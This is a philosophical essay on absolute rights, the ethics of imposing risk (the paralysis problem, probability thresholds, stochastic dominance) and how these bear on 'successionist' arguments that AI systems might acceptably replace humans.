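# Absolute rights and the risk of killing people in a transition to AI

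## Absolute rights, risk and the replacement of humans by AI

Absolutism about rights is the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good they would do. It belongs to deontology, the family of moral theories on which an act can be wrong even though it produces the best available results. Under consequentialism, results alone determine what is right. Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, measures results in happiness or welfare. Absolutists have a clear answer when everyone can foresee that an act will kill someone, but a much less clear one when it only might. This uncertainty matters to a recent debate about artificial intelligence, in which some writers argue that AI systems could acceptably replace human beings.

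### Constraints

Deontologists often begin with a case called Transplant. Five of a surgeon's patients will die without new organs, and a healthy sixth patient could supply them all. If nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist seems bound to say that the surgeon may, and indeed should, kill the healthy patient, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains. Anyone who rejects that conclusion probably accepts a constraint, which is a moral prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would have better results. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that a constraint does not stem from a special relationship, unlike a parent's duty to her own child. The surgeon owes it to any stranger not to kill him.

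In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a defence of the minimal state, Robert Nozick (1974) called such prohibitions side constraints. They limit how people may pursue their goals, and obeying them is not itself a goal to maximise. Suppose that W is about to murder X, Y and Z, and that A can stop him only by killing B, who is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that on Nozick's view A must not kill B, even though three murders will follow. If the only aim were to minimise murders, A should kill B.

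Nozick's reason was the separateness of persons. A man who sits through a painful operation to avoid worse pain later bears the cost and also gets the benefit. When one person suffers for the sake of others, no one is compensated for the loss in that way. "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives," Nozick wrote, and talk of an overall social good hides this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick finds the argument suggestive but incomplete. A utilitarian can hold that reducing total cost is always rational, and that the man's operation is a special case of this, without treating society as a single large person. Nozick has to deny this and say that benefits can make up for costs only within one life. Even then, he has to show how it follows from no one being obliged to make the sacrifice that whoever imposes it wrongs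 the victim.

Teaching notes from Pomona College raise a different worry, using the case of a sheriff who can save several innocent people only by killing one. If he must never kill innocent people and must also protect them from being killed, he seems unable to do right. Nozick avoids the dilemma because the basic rights he recognises are negative, which means they forbid certain acts against other people but create no general duty to rescue. A sheriff who refuses to kill lets people die but violates nobody's rights. By the same reasoning, a company that holds back an AI system that would have cured diseases does not violate the rights of the patients it might have saved. Many people will find this conclusion too convenient, and a deontologist who accepts duties of rescue can reject it.

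### Absolute and moderate versions

An absolute constraint is one that no amount of good can override, but a constraint need not be absolute. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe held that some constraints are absolute, and Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally taught that the constraint against intentionally killing an innocent person is. Kant was prepared to endorse the saying "do justice though the world perish". Nozick is a good guide to how constraints work, but it is less clear that he thought them absolute. In a footnote he raised the possibility that constraints might give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and Boaheng and Cooper, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, take him to be acknowledging that it is permissible to violate rights in such circumstances.

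Moderate deontology is the view that moral constraints carry great weight but may be broken when enough good is at stake. On one version, a person may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. In *Deontology*, Rawling calls prohibitions that hold only up to a certain point "threshold constraints". Some moderates set that point at the same level for every wrong, while others set it higher for graver wrongs.

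The moderate view permits violating a right to prevent a large enough catastrophe, but its holders must then say where the threshold lies, and why it is a thousand lives, for example, and not nine hundred. A threshold also has an odd result when the number of lives at stake falls one short of it. It might then seem permissible to put one more person in danger so that the killing that saves everyone becomes permissible. Absolutists avoid both problems, but they must sometimes allow a disaster that one wrongful act would have prevented.

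The word "threshold" has another use in discussions of risk, and confusing the two makes the subject hard to follow. A probability threshold is the probability of breaking a constraint above which an act is forbidden whatever its benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a rule that permits an act only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below 0.1%. A moderate's threshold, such as a thousand lives, is the amount of good needed to justify even a certain killing. An absolutist could therefore adopt the 0.1% rule and still maintain that no benefit would justify a killing known in advance.

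### What an agent does and what an agent can know

Infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means infringing it without sufficient justification. A hiker who smashes a stranger's window to reach a telephone and call an ambulance infringes the owner's property right. Most people would say that she does not violate it, though she probably owes him for the glass. If a right is absolute, every infringement is a violation, because no justification could be sufficient. Unlike justification, consent prevents an act from infringing a right at all. A boxer who agrees to a match, for example, waives his right not to be hit by his opponent.

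The hiker knows what she is doing to the window, but people often do not know what their acts will do. Philosophers separate what an agent ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given her evidence. The standard example, from Frank Jackson, concerns a doctor called Jill whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the cure given all the facts, but given her evidence she clearly ought to prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best.

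The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on uncertainty attaches numbers to the case. Let a perfect cure be worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, with B and C equally likely to be the cure. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For B, and likewise for C, that is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0,

against 90 for A. An absolutist may well object to putting a price on death in this way, but he will want the same verdict about Jill, and the verdict depends on what she has reason to believe. If she prescribed B and it turned out to be the cure, she would have been lucky and still blameworthy.

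Jill's lucky prescription is a case of risk imposition, which means acting in a way that may harm another person. Risk imposition is "pure" when no harm follows.

Probability here means probability given the agent's evidence, which can differ from the agent's confidence. A developer who convinces himself that his system is harmless, despite test results that suggest otherwise, has not made it safer or lowered the probability that matters for judging him. The evidence may not support a precise figure. When it is thin, some philosophers use a range of probabilities instead, which makes any rule with a sharp numerical limit harder to apply.

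### Successionism

Successionism is the view that replacing humans with AI systems could be acceptable, or even good. Some supporters claim only that AI systems should replace people in making the decisions that steer the future. Others make the stronger claim that a world of artificial minds and no humans could be as good as a human world, or better.

The stronger claim is several decades old. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a short philosophical commentary, traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994, who both suggested that replacement might be desirable under the right conditions. Its current defenders mostly argue from utilitarian premises. They hold that welfare matters equally whoever has it, and that advanced AI systems will quite likely be conscious, or at least have preferences that count. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, AI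 systems that displaced humanity would leave a civilisation behind, possibly a very large and happy one. These defenders conclude that human extinction by AI would not destroy nearly all future value, contrary to what much of the usual case for delaying AI assumes.

Critics answer that nobody has shown an AI civilisation to be worth anything like as much as a human one. Defenders of replacement reply that nobody has shown the opposite either, and that presuming in favour of humans is prejudice based on species. This reply has some force against critics who are confident that an AI civilisation would be worth less, but it gives no positive reason to replace humans, which probably could not be undone.

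The defenders generally grant that the death of everyone now alive would be terrible for those who died. But they argue that delay would also harm people, since advanced AI might bring medical advances in time to save some who will otherwise die. They therefore recommend accepting some chance that people will be killed, for the sake of present patients as well as future minds, but they do not recommend killing anyone.

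Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want humanity preserved, but propose artificial successors as a fallback in case a slow threat, such as climate change or a series of incurable viruses, brings the species to the brink of extinction. The successors would be humanoid robots that learn to reproduce our salient characteristics by imitation, and they should be at least sentient or rational. Their premise is that "humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value". "Absolute" describes the worth of humankind as a whole, which Lavazza and Vilaça think we could partly pass on to successors. An absolute right, by contrast, belongs to a particular person, and creating successors cannot make up for violating it.

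The proposal's most serious difficulty concerns consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça allow that the heirs might have no subjective experience at all. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* asks how many of us would want a much longer life if we had to spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even while acquiring encyclopaedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at the piano. Its author suspects that few would, and a whole world in that condition seems no more attractive. The commentary is more favourable to conscious successors, and most favourable to a "benign" extinction in which the species disappears but its members survive by becoming something else.

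### Why the route matters

Philosophers who write about human extinction distinguish going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state that follows. In one thought experiment, a catastrophe kills ten billion people in each of two worlds. The first world had eleven billion people, so one billion survive, but the second had only ten billion, so nobody does. Some philosophers think the second catastrophe is far worse because it also prevents everything that future generations would have enjoyed. Others deny that it is worse, because the same number of people died and nobody is left to miss what future generations would have had.

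The successionist argument is about the loss from humanity being extinct, beyond the deaths themselves. If AI systems carry on in our place, that further loss shrinks, or on an optimistic view disappears, but ten billion people still die.

A rights theorist therefore wants to know how existing people would be replaced. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would end without anyone infringing a right. If a government killed the last ten thousand people to clear land for data centres, it would infringe ten thousand rights to life, and the happiness of the minds running in those data centres would not justify the killing. Many routes fall between these two. People might lose their homes, their livelihoods or their say in government without dying, and whether that infringes their rights depends on what they were entitled to and what they agreed to.

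Adding artificial minds to the beneficiaries does not help the government's case with an absolutist, because it only increases the benefit, and an absolute constraint applies however large the benefit is. Conscious AI systems, once they exist, may well have rights of their own. But a right not to be killed or enslaved does not imply a right to have been created or to take someone else's place.

The replacement of humans by AI is a harder case than usual for moderate deontologists. They hold that moral constraints can be overridden when enough good is at stake, and a civilisation of artificial minds spread over many worlds might contain more good than any threshold they would have thought to set. They can reply that the good of creating new beings counts for little or nothing towards the threshold, but unlike absolutists, they have to argue for that.

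Deliberate killing to make room for AI is thus an easy case for absolutism, and hardly anyone proposes it. The practical disputes are about transition policies, which are actions by a developer or a state that move the world towards AI systems replacing humans. For example, a laboratory might release a powerful system that will probably do what its designers want, or a government might hand over the running of hospitals or power grids to AI. Nobody involved aims at a death, which matters greatly under the doctrine of double effect, and perhaps nobody will die. But on the evidence available at the time, there is some probability that people will. Nozick saw that risk was a problem for a theory built on rights and gave part of a chapter to it. The absolutist holds that no benefit could justify killing even one innocent person to bring about such a transition, and must now explain what that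 implies for a policy that only might kill someone.

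## Why forbidding every risk would forbid almost every action

Suppose that an act has some probability, p, of killing an innocent person. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three rules that an absolutist could apply to it:

- The zero-tolerance rule forbids the act, whatever its benefits, if p is above 0.
- The certainty rule forbids the act, whatever its benefits, only if p is 1. If p is any lower, a large enough benefit can justify the act.
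- A probability threshold sets the limit somewhere between the two, for example at 0.1%.

Huemer criticizes all three rules, and thinks the simplest remedy is to replace absolutism with a view on which enough good can outweigh any reason. Some defend the threshold rule, but much of its appeal comes from the faults of the other two.

### Zero tolerance and certainty

The zero-tolerance rule can seem natural to an absolutist, who may reason that if no amount of good can outweigh a killing, then a killing is infinitely bad. Any fraction of an infinite quantity is still infinite, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone would count as decisively against an act as certainty would.

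Hardly anything has a probability of zero. Kant held that people must always keep their promises, but whatever someone does, there is some chance that she is breaking a promise she has forgotten. Huemer points out that a Kantian who applies zero tolerance to promises must therefore conclude that every act is wrong, even staying in bed, so the rule cannot help her choose between acts. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. No court is ever absolutely certain of a defendant's guilt, so under zero tolerance no court could punish anyone. Huemer allows that other absolute prohibitions may have somewhat less sweeping results. This is probably true of a prohibition on killing, since staying in bed rarely kills people, but it would still rule out most ordinary activities.

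The certainty rule has the opposite fault. Almost nothing is certain, so an absolute constraint would almost never apply. A man who fires a pistol at a stranger's head from a metre away is not certain to kill him, since the pistol may jam, so a large enough benefit could justify the shot. Huemer notes that the rule leaves room for an absolutist to require a benefit far larger than the expected harm. The absolutist would then be applying the moderate deontologist's view to practically every choice people face.

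Neither rule is much use for judging a transition policy. Under the certainty rule, a laboratory could release a new system that its tests showed had a 99.9% chance of killing someone, if the benefits were great enough. Zero tolerance would forbid the release even if the chance were one in a trillion, but it would also forbid the laboratory's staff from driving to work, because driving carries some risk of killing someone. An absolutist who objects to the release therefore needs to do more than point out that it might kill someone.

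### The paralysis problem

When the zero-tolerance rule takes the form of a right, it leads to an objection known as the paralysis problem:

1. Everyone has a right that others not put them at risk of harm.
2. Rights are absolute, so no benefit can justify acting against one.
3. Almost every act puts somebody at risk of harm.
4. Therefore almost every act is wrong.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, illustrates the problem with a man who makes toast. When the man presses down the lever of his toaster, there is some chance, which Smith puts at something like one in billions, that he will start a fire in which his neighbour dies. The neighbour could die in a fire anyway, so only the chance that he will die because of the toast matters. That chance is above zero, so if the three premises are true, the man is not permitted to make toast.

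The third premise is the hardest to deny. Saying that a chance of one in billions is so small that it is no risk at all amounts to adopting a probability threshold below which risks do not count.

Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that "actions that risk crossing another's boundary pose serious problems for a natural-rights position." Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, the description of a research project, attributes his difficulty to his assumptions that rights are absolute and that the right against a risk of harm is as strong as the right against the harm itself. He considered banning all risky acts, or allowing them on condition that the agent compensates anyone whose rights are eventually violated. According to the project description, neither solution is entirely satisfactory. A ban would rule out almost every action, and compensation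 has its own difficulties, the most obvious being that it is impossible to compensate someone who has been killed.

Nozick also tried to explain why people may drive cars, run trains and dig mines but may not play Russian roulette on each other, even when the roulette is no more dangerous. He said that the roulette has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith doubts this. Making toast would be no worse in a country where few people owned toasters, and playing roulette on strangers would be little better in a country that treasured the custom. It is also awkward for an absolutist to appeal to social value, because no amount of value is supposed to outweigh an absolute right. Nozick would have to argue that value helps determine what the right covers.

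Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that there is a right against risk. According to Stockholm University's account, she argued in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) that anyone who accepts such a right must draw a line between risks that violate it and risks that do not, and that the line would be vague. She also thought that accepting the right would multiply rights implausibly. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) agrees that an unqualified right against risk is hopeless, since a society that respected it would have to give up a great deal of freedom and most of its technology. But he adds that a moral theory based on rights cannot treat putting people at risk as generally unobjectionable.

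### A right only against harm

One way to escape paralysis is to reject the first premise and say that people have a right against harm but no right against risk. The man with the toaster then infringes nobody's rights unless he starts a fire that hurts someone.

Steigleder sets out an argument by Stephen Perry that gives this view some support. Suppose that about 25% of adult men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work develop a severe respiratory disease. If the world is deterministic, some of the men have physical characteristics that allow the toxin to make them ill and the others do not, so the 25% risk that each worker seems to run reflects our ignorance of which men are which. A worker without those characteristics will not fall ill, and the "risk" has no effect on him. Perry concludes that risks are not harms. He still thinks that putting people at risk can infringe their rights,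 because they have an interest in not being harmed and a further interest in that interest being secure.

Smith's case of Russian roulette suggests that Perry is right to stop short of the harm-only view. One man puts a bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. The gunman imposes a pure risk, causing no injury or fear, yet this looks very much like an infringement of the sleeper's rights. No amount of pleasure for the gunman or his friends could justify it, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could properly punish him afterwards. If the sleeper had only a right against harm, it is hard to see which of his rights the gunman infringed.

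The harm-only view also leaves people without guidance when they need it. Like Jill with her three drugs, they have to act on their evidence, but whether an act infringes a right of this kind depends on how things turn out. Whether the sleeper's right forbids the gunman to pull the trigger depends on which chamber is under the hammer, and he cannot see that before he fires. Similarly, the act of the man with the toaster is innocent if there is no fire and absolutely forbidden if there is a fatal one, and he will find out which only afterwards.

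A defender of the view can reply that rights determine who has been wronged, and that a separate principle against recklessness determines what to do beforehand. This is coherent, but an absolutist then has to say how likely a killing must be before recklessness becomes wrong whatever the benefits, and Huemer's three rules are again the candidates. The reply also leaves a gap noted in Stockholm University's project description. Whether a person may defend himself or claim compensation depends on whether he has a right, not merely on whether the other person is acting wrongly. A bystander who wants to grab the gunman's arm has to act before he can find out whether the chamber was loaded.

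Claire Finkelstein and John Oberdiek have tried to give the right against risk its own justification. Finkelstein argues that exposure to risk itself makes people worse off, and Oberdiek that it narrows their options and so reduces their autonomy. If either is correct, the sleeper did lose something. But using the toaster also imposes a small loss of the same kind on the neighbour, so the right would again forbid almost every action unless it is weaker when the risk is smaller.

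### McCarthy's proposal

David McCarthy accepts that consequence about the neighbour. In a 1997 paper, he argued that imposing any risk on someone, however slight, infringes a right, but that many such infringements are permissible. He therefore keeps the first and third premises of the paralysis problem and rejects the second. His example against absolute rights resembles the one about the hiker and the window. Someone who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from another person's large stockpile when there is no time to ask.

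McCarthy, and Michael Zimmerman in a similar account, measure the strength of a right against risk by multiplying the badness of the possible harm by its probability. A person therefore has a claim against a one-in-six chance of death that is more than a hundred million times as strong as the claim against a one-in-a-billion chance. A very small benefit can outweigh the weaker claim, so making toast is usually permissible, while playing Russian roulette for fun is not.

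The usual reply is that this trivialises rights. Most toast is eaten only for a moment's pleasure, and Smith finds it jarring that a person's right could count for so little. This reply does not depend on absolutism, since someone could agree that a dying man may take the drug and still believe that a craving for toast is the wrong kind of reason for infringing anyone's right. McCarthy can answer that the right is only as trivial as the risk, and that saying so hardly insults the neighbour. This is a fair answer, but it leaves a right that lacks most of the usual features of one. The neighbour may not smash the toaster to protect himself, and nobody may punish the man for making toast.

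Smith thinks a second objection is more serious. Suppose a man picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet. He spins the cylinder and fires at his neighbour. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of death is one in 600,000, and with enough revolvers it would fall below the chance that making toast will kill someone. Under McCarthy's formula, the neighbour would then have a weaker claim against the roulette than against the toast. McCarthy explains the difference by saying that the roulette player intends to impose a risk and the man making toast does not. But suppose the toaster is broken, and somebody offers the man a slice of toast to play this game on his neighbour. He wants only the toast and may even regret the risk, yet his behaviour is hardly any better. Intention therefore does not seem to explain this case, though it may well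 matter elsewhere in the ethics of risk.

An absolutist cannot accept McCarthy's proposal as it stands, because it allows every right to be outweighed. She could adopt half of it and hold that the right not to be killed is absolute, while the right against risk gives way to sufficient benefits. But killings are almost never certain in advance, so the weaker right would govern nearly every decision about whether to endanger someone, and she would be back at the certainty rule.

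### Paralysis from unforeseeable harms

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming absolute rights or a right against risk, so it is also a problem for moderate deontologists. It rests on two asymmetries that most deontologists accept: reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit.

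In a case of Philippa Foot's, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, and the only way to reach them in time is along a narrow path where she would run over and kill someone. Most people think she must stop. The difference between doing and allowing harm does not fully explain why, because by driving on she would also be actively saving five people. Deontologists seem to need to add that the killing also counts for more than the rescue.

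A driver who goes to the supermarket for milk slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and hence which child is born. That child will grow up, drive, and affect further conceptions. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably altered at least one conception if it changes the timing of about 700,000 days in people's lives, counting each person's day separately. Any trip to the shops might reach that figure, though not every trip does, and the effects spread through later generations. Over time the driver can expect to cause hundreds or thousands of road deaths, perhaps millions, and to prevent about as many.

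Deontologists cannot simply offset the deaths an action causes with the deaths it prevents. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a sealed box containing enchanted dice. Anyone who shakes the box gains $1. A roll below the average saves a life, and any other roll kills someone. A deontologist should say that shaking the box is wrong, and MacAskill and Mogensen think a trip to the supermarket is much the same.

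People will also die in the distant future if the driver stays at home, but she will only have allowed those deaths. The reasoning is easier to follow with a simplified calculation. Suppose that both options lead to h harms and b benefits of equal size. Let each benefit count for 1, whether the driver produces it or merely allows it. Let each harm count for a if she allows it and for a larger number, k, if she causes it, and let g be the value of the groceries. Then the two options score

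going out: g + b − kh

staying in: b − ah

and going out is better only if g is greater than (k − a)h. Since g is the value of some milk and h may run into the thousands, she should stay at home, and she should do as little as possible there too. An opponent of AI could not use the argument selectively, because campaigning against a new system alters who is born as surely as releasing it does.

One might object that producing a benefit should count for more than allowing one, which would strengthen the case for going out. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case in which you can use a single vial of medicine to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. Clearly you should let the five be saved, even though you would only be allowing that benefit.

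They regard the conclusion as absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the asymmetries. They also consider several ways of avoiding it. James Lenman has argued that effects nobody could foresee have no bearing on whether an act is right. But "unforeseeable" cannot just mean "less likely than some fixed figure". Suppose that pressing a button brings you a modest benefit and has a chance just below that figure of killing one person. If you then learned that it would, with the same chance, kill a million people, you would surely need to reconsider whether to press it.

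It also doesn't help much that the harms come about through other people's choices, or through causes too complex to trace. It seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator even if a competitor would otherwise supply them, and wrong to press a button on a mysterious machine that will somehow kill a man in the front row. But in both cases the agent knows that her act will contribute to deaths of a particular kind, whereas the driver knows only that her trip will contribute to some deaths and prevent others. A deontologist could think this difference matters, but she would have to explain why.

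MacAskill and Mogensen are less sure that staying still counts as merely allowing what follows. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until he suffocates, you have done more than allow him to die. They think such cases are unusual, and that any other way of minimising the harm one does would be almost as unappealing as sitting motionless.

Their preferred way out is to work for the long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The possible benefits are then as vast as the harms and may justify acting. But this covers only acts that serve such a purpose: "your every motion must be at the service of posterity." *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt that it covers even those. Whatever makes a long human future more likely also makes suffering on an enormous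 scale more likely, and on MacAskill and Mogensen's own premises, causing that suffering would matter far more than causing an equal amount of happiness. This objection seems correct, at least if the asymmetry between harming and benefiting is as strong for whole futures as for the driver on the narrow path.

The forum reply also argues that ordinary acts may be permissible because they produce far more benefits than harms. Most lives are long and mostly free of pain, and most deontologists think it permissible to have children, which also sets off an endless chain of harms and benefits. This argument has force against the dice example, where the agent weighs lives saved directly against lives taken. It is weaker against the comparison with staying at home, because b appears on both sides of that calculation and cancels out however large it is.

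A better suggestion from the same source uses the example of a bank robber called Eric. You cut him off in traffic without knowing his plans, so he robs the bank a few minutes late and the robbery goes somewhat differently. In a sense you caused the robbery that took place, but you did not harm its victims. Perhaps the driver who goes out for milk likewise only replaces one set of future accidents with another. The comparison is imperfect, because Eric would have robbed the same people anyway, while some of those who die on the road after the trip for milk would otherwise have lived.

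A different reply, which *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits to David O'Brien, appeals to double effect. The driver neither intends the distant deaths nor uses them as a means to get her milk, so a constraint only on intended harm would permit her trip. But it would also permit Foot's driver to run over the person on the path, since that death is unintended too. Deontologists who want to forbid that killing need a constraint on some unintended harms, and they must explain why it does not cover the distant deaths.

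## Setting a probability above which an action is forbidden

An absolutist who wants to let people make toast but not shoot at strangers needs a rule somewhere between zero tolerance and certainty. The threshold rule uses a probability, t, which is greater than 0 and less than 1. Let p be the probability, on the agent's evidence, that an act breaks an absolute constraint. As Huemer states the rule:

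- If p is above t, the act is wrong however much good it would do.
- If p is below t, the act is permissible if its consequences are good enough.

An act is therefore not permissible just because its probability of killing someone is below the threshold t. If t is 0.1%, a surgeon still may not run a 0.05% risk of killing her patient to save herself a walk to the supply cupboard.

The rule is attractive because it absolutely forbids both killings known in advance and acts like firing the pistol from a metre away, while still permitting acts like making toast. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* gives another reason to take it seriously. Suppose that whether an act is permissible depends only on its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, and not on what else the agent could do. Suppose also that a theory reaches a verdict on every act, permits some acts that might break a constraint,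 and absolutely forbids some that are not certain to break one. The paper proves that such a theory must set a limit on risk. The limit could apply to a quantity other than probability, such as the expected number of killings, but an absolutist who rejects both zero tolerance and the certainty rule will find it hard to avoid some kind of threshold.

### A limit on acts and a limit within a right

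The threshold rule limits the probability that an act breaks a constraint. Some philosophers instead make the limit part of a right. On a view that Smith calls the High Risk Thesis, each of us has a right that others not expose us to more than a certain chance of harm.

The two views differ in the case of the sleeper and the gunman. If both set the limit at 1%, both imply that the gunman acted wrongly. The High Risk Thesis also implies that he infringed the sleeper's right, although the chamber was empty. The threshold rule alone does not imply this, because it is compatible with the view that people have a right only against being harmed.

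The threshold rule also covers cases that have little to do with risks of harm. A judge who sends a defendant to prison knows what she is doing to him but may not know whether he committed the crime, so the probability that matters is the probability that he is innocent. A limit on acts also takes into account everyone an act might kill, whereas a right belongs to one person. An act that puts a great many people in slight danger may therefore be forbidden under one and allowed under the other.

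### Why 0.28 and not 0.27?

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, illustrates the most familiar objection to the rule with an example about a promise. A man gets tickets to a game, then remembers that he may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. He cannot reach her to ask. If the threshold lies between 0.27 and 0.28, he is permitted to go to the game if the probability that he promised is 0.27, but not if it is 0.28.

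Such a threshold seems arbitrary in two ways. It is hard to see why an act should switch abruptly from permissible to forbidden at any probability. If it does, it is hard to see why the switch comes at one probability rather than another, or how anyone could find out where it is. Tarsney credits the objection to Douglas Portmore and to Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. According to Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018), Shelly Kagan had earlier complained that any such threshold would be arbitrary.

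The jump looks stranger when lives are at stake. Suppose the threshold for killing is 0.1%. A public health programme that would save a thousand people, with a 0.099% chance of killing someone who never agreed to take part, might be permissible. A programme that would save a million people, with a 0.101% chance of killing such a person, would be absolutely forbidden. Saving 999,000 more people would not justify an additional risk of two in 100,000.

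Defenders might compare the threshold to a speed limit, which is useful even if 50 could as well have been 48. But a speed limit exists because a legislature chose it, while a moral threshold is supposed to apply before anyone chooses it. Defenders might also say that the threshold is vague, like the number of hairs that separates a bald man from one who is not. That is plausible, and it removes the false precision of 0.27, but it does not explain why the vague region is near 0.1% rather than 10%.

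Moderate deontologists also have to say where their threshold lies, as the question about a thousand lives showed, but they can handle probability more easily. Huemer suggests that they discount the reason against a killing by its probability, much as McCarthy does with rights against risk, so that the benefit needed to justify an act rises smoothly with the chance of a death. An absolutist cannot give the reason against killing a finite weight and discount it in this way, because a large enough benefit would then justify even a certain killing.

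### Isaacs's knowledge rule

An absolutist might avoid choosing a number by relying on the distinction people already draw between knowing something and not knowing it. Isaacs (2014) proposes such a rule in *Duty and knowledge*, although Lee-Stronach's thesis reports that he does not ultimately endorse it. As Tarsney describes it, a morally risky act is permissible only if the agent knows that it would not be of a forbidden kind.

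People ordinarily claim to know many things that are not absolutely certain. The man using his toaster knows, in the ordinary sense, that he is not about to kill his neighbour, so the rule permits him to use it. The man with the tickets does not know that he made no promise, so the rule requires him to go and paint. Tarsney calls the rule a "close cousin" of the threshold view, assuming that knowing something requires being sufficiently confident of it. If so, the rule implies a threshold, but one that comes from the nature of knowledge. A critic can still ask how much confidence knowledge requires and why, but everyone faces that question, whatever they think about rights.

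The rule has trouble with small chances that the agent knows about. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a driver, Gary, who owns a safe car and a very dangerous one, and knows there is a one-in-n chance that someone has secretly switched them. Barrington thinks Gary may drive if n is large enough. But it is doubtful that Gary knows he will not kill anyone. Many philosophers hold that a lottery ticket's owner who has only the odds to go on does not know that it will lose, however many tickets there are. Suppose an airline knows from its records that one flight in ten million kills somebody on the ground. By the same reasoning, it does not know that today's flight will be harmless, so the rule forbids it to fly. The rule might allow an airline with equally dangerous planes but no such records to fly, which would make keeping records a mistake.

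Knowledge also requires truth. If the toaster starts a fatal fire, the man did not know it was harmless, so under the rule he should not have used it. Yet he had the same evidence as millions of people who made toast that morning without killing anyone. The harm-only view faces the same objection.

### Deriving a threshold from stochastic dominance

Tarsney tries to derive the threshold from a general principle of rational choice, known as stochastic dominance, which makes no mention of duties or thresholds. One option stochastically dominates another when two conditions hold:

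1. For every level of value x, the first option is at least as likely as the second to turn out at least as good as x.
2. For some level x, it is more likely to.

He illustrates this with a fair coin and two tickets. One ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the other pays $2 if it lands tails. The heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, so the tails ticket is not better in every outcome. But both give a 0.5 chance of winning at least $1, and only the tails ticket gives any chance of winning $2. The tails ticket therefore dominates the heads ticket. It would be very odd to choose the heads ticket, because however good a result a dominated option might give, the option that dominates it is at least as likely to give a result at least that good.

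Dominance suits an absolutist because it needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, not a sum of their values. Adding up infinite values leads to zero tolerance for any risk of breaking a constraint. It can also give no answer, because if an act might either break a constraint or fulfil an absolute duty, its expected value is ∞ + (−∞), which is undefined.

In the promise case, suppose that seeing the game is worth 20 to the man and that painting the house, if he never promised to, is worth 5. Suppose too that he believes in an absolute duty to keep promises. Tarsney represents keeping the promise by +∞ and breaking it by −∞, following a model by Colyvan, Cox and Steele. The infinities mark the top and bottom of the scale, so nobody has to believe in infinite quantities of rightness. If p is the probability that he promised, the values are:

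| | He promised (p) | He did not promise (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | +∞ | +5 |
| Going to the game | −∞ | +20 |

The next table gives the probability that each option turns out at least as good as each possible value.

| | At least −∞ | At least +5 | At least +20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | 1 | p | p |
| Going to the game | 1 | 1 − p | 1 − p | 0 |

If p is above 0, painting has the higher probability in the columns for +5 and +∞, and the two options are equal in the column for −∞. Whether painting dominates therefore depends on the column for +20, where its probability is p and the game's is 1 − p. If p is at least 0.5, painting dominates and the man must not go to the game. If p is 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has a 0.49 chance, so painting no longer dominates.

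Tarsney gets the same figure if the man knows he agreed to help but doubts whether the promise binds him, because he was on strong painkillers at the time. Probabiliorism was Catholic moral theologians' name for the view that someone may take a moral risk only if the act is more likely than not to be permissible.

The threshold can differ from 0.5. Suppose the man's team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and watching it lose would be worth −10. The game is then worth 20 only if he made no promise and his team wins, which has a probability of ⅔ × (1 − p). Painting dominates when p ≥ ⅔ × (1 − p), which means when p is at least 0.4.

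### What the derivation assumes about restraint

The threshold depends largely on the value of +∞ for painting. Suppose that breaking a promise is still infinitely bad but keeping one has no extra value, so that painting is worth 5 whether or not the man promised. Painting then has no chance of being worth 20, while the game has a chance of 1 − p, so painting can dominate only if p is 1. Dominance would allow him to go to the game even if he were 99.9% sure that he had promised, and the absolutist would have derived the certainty rule.

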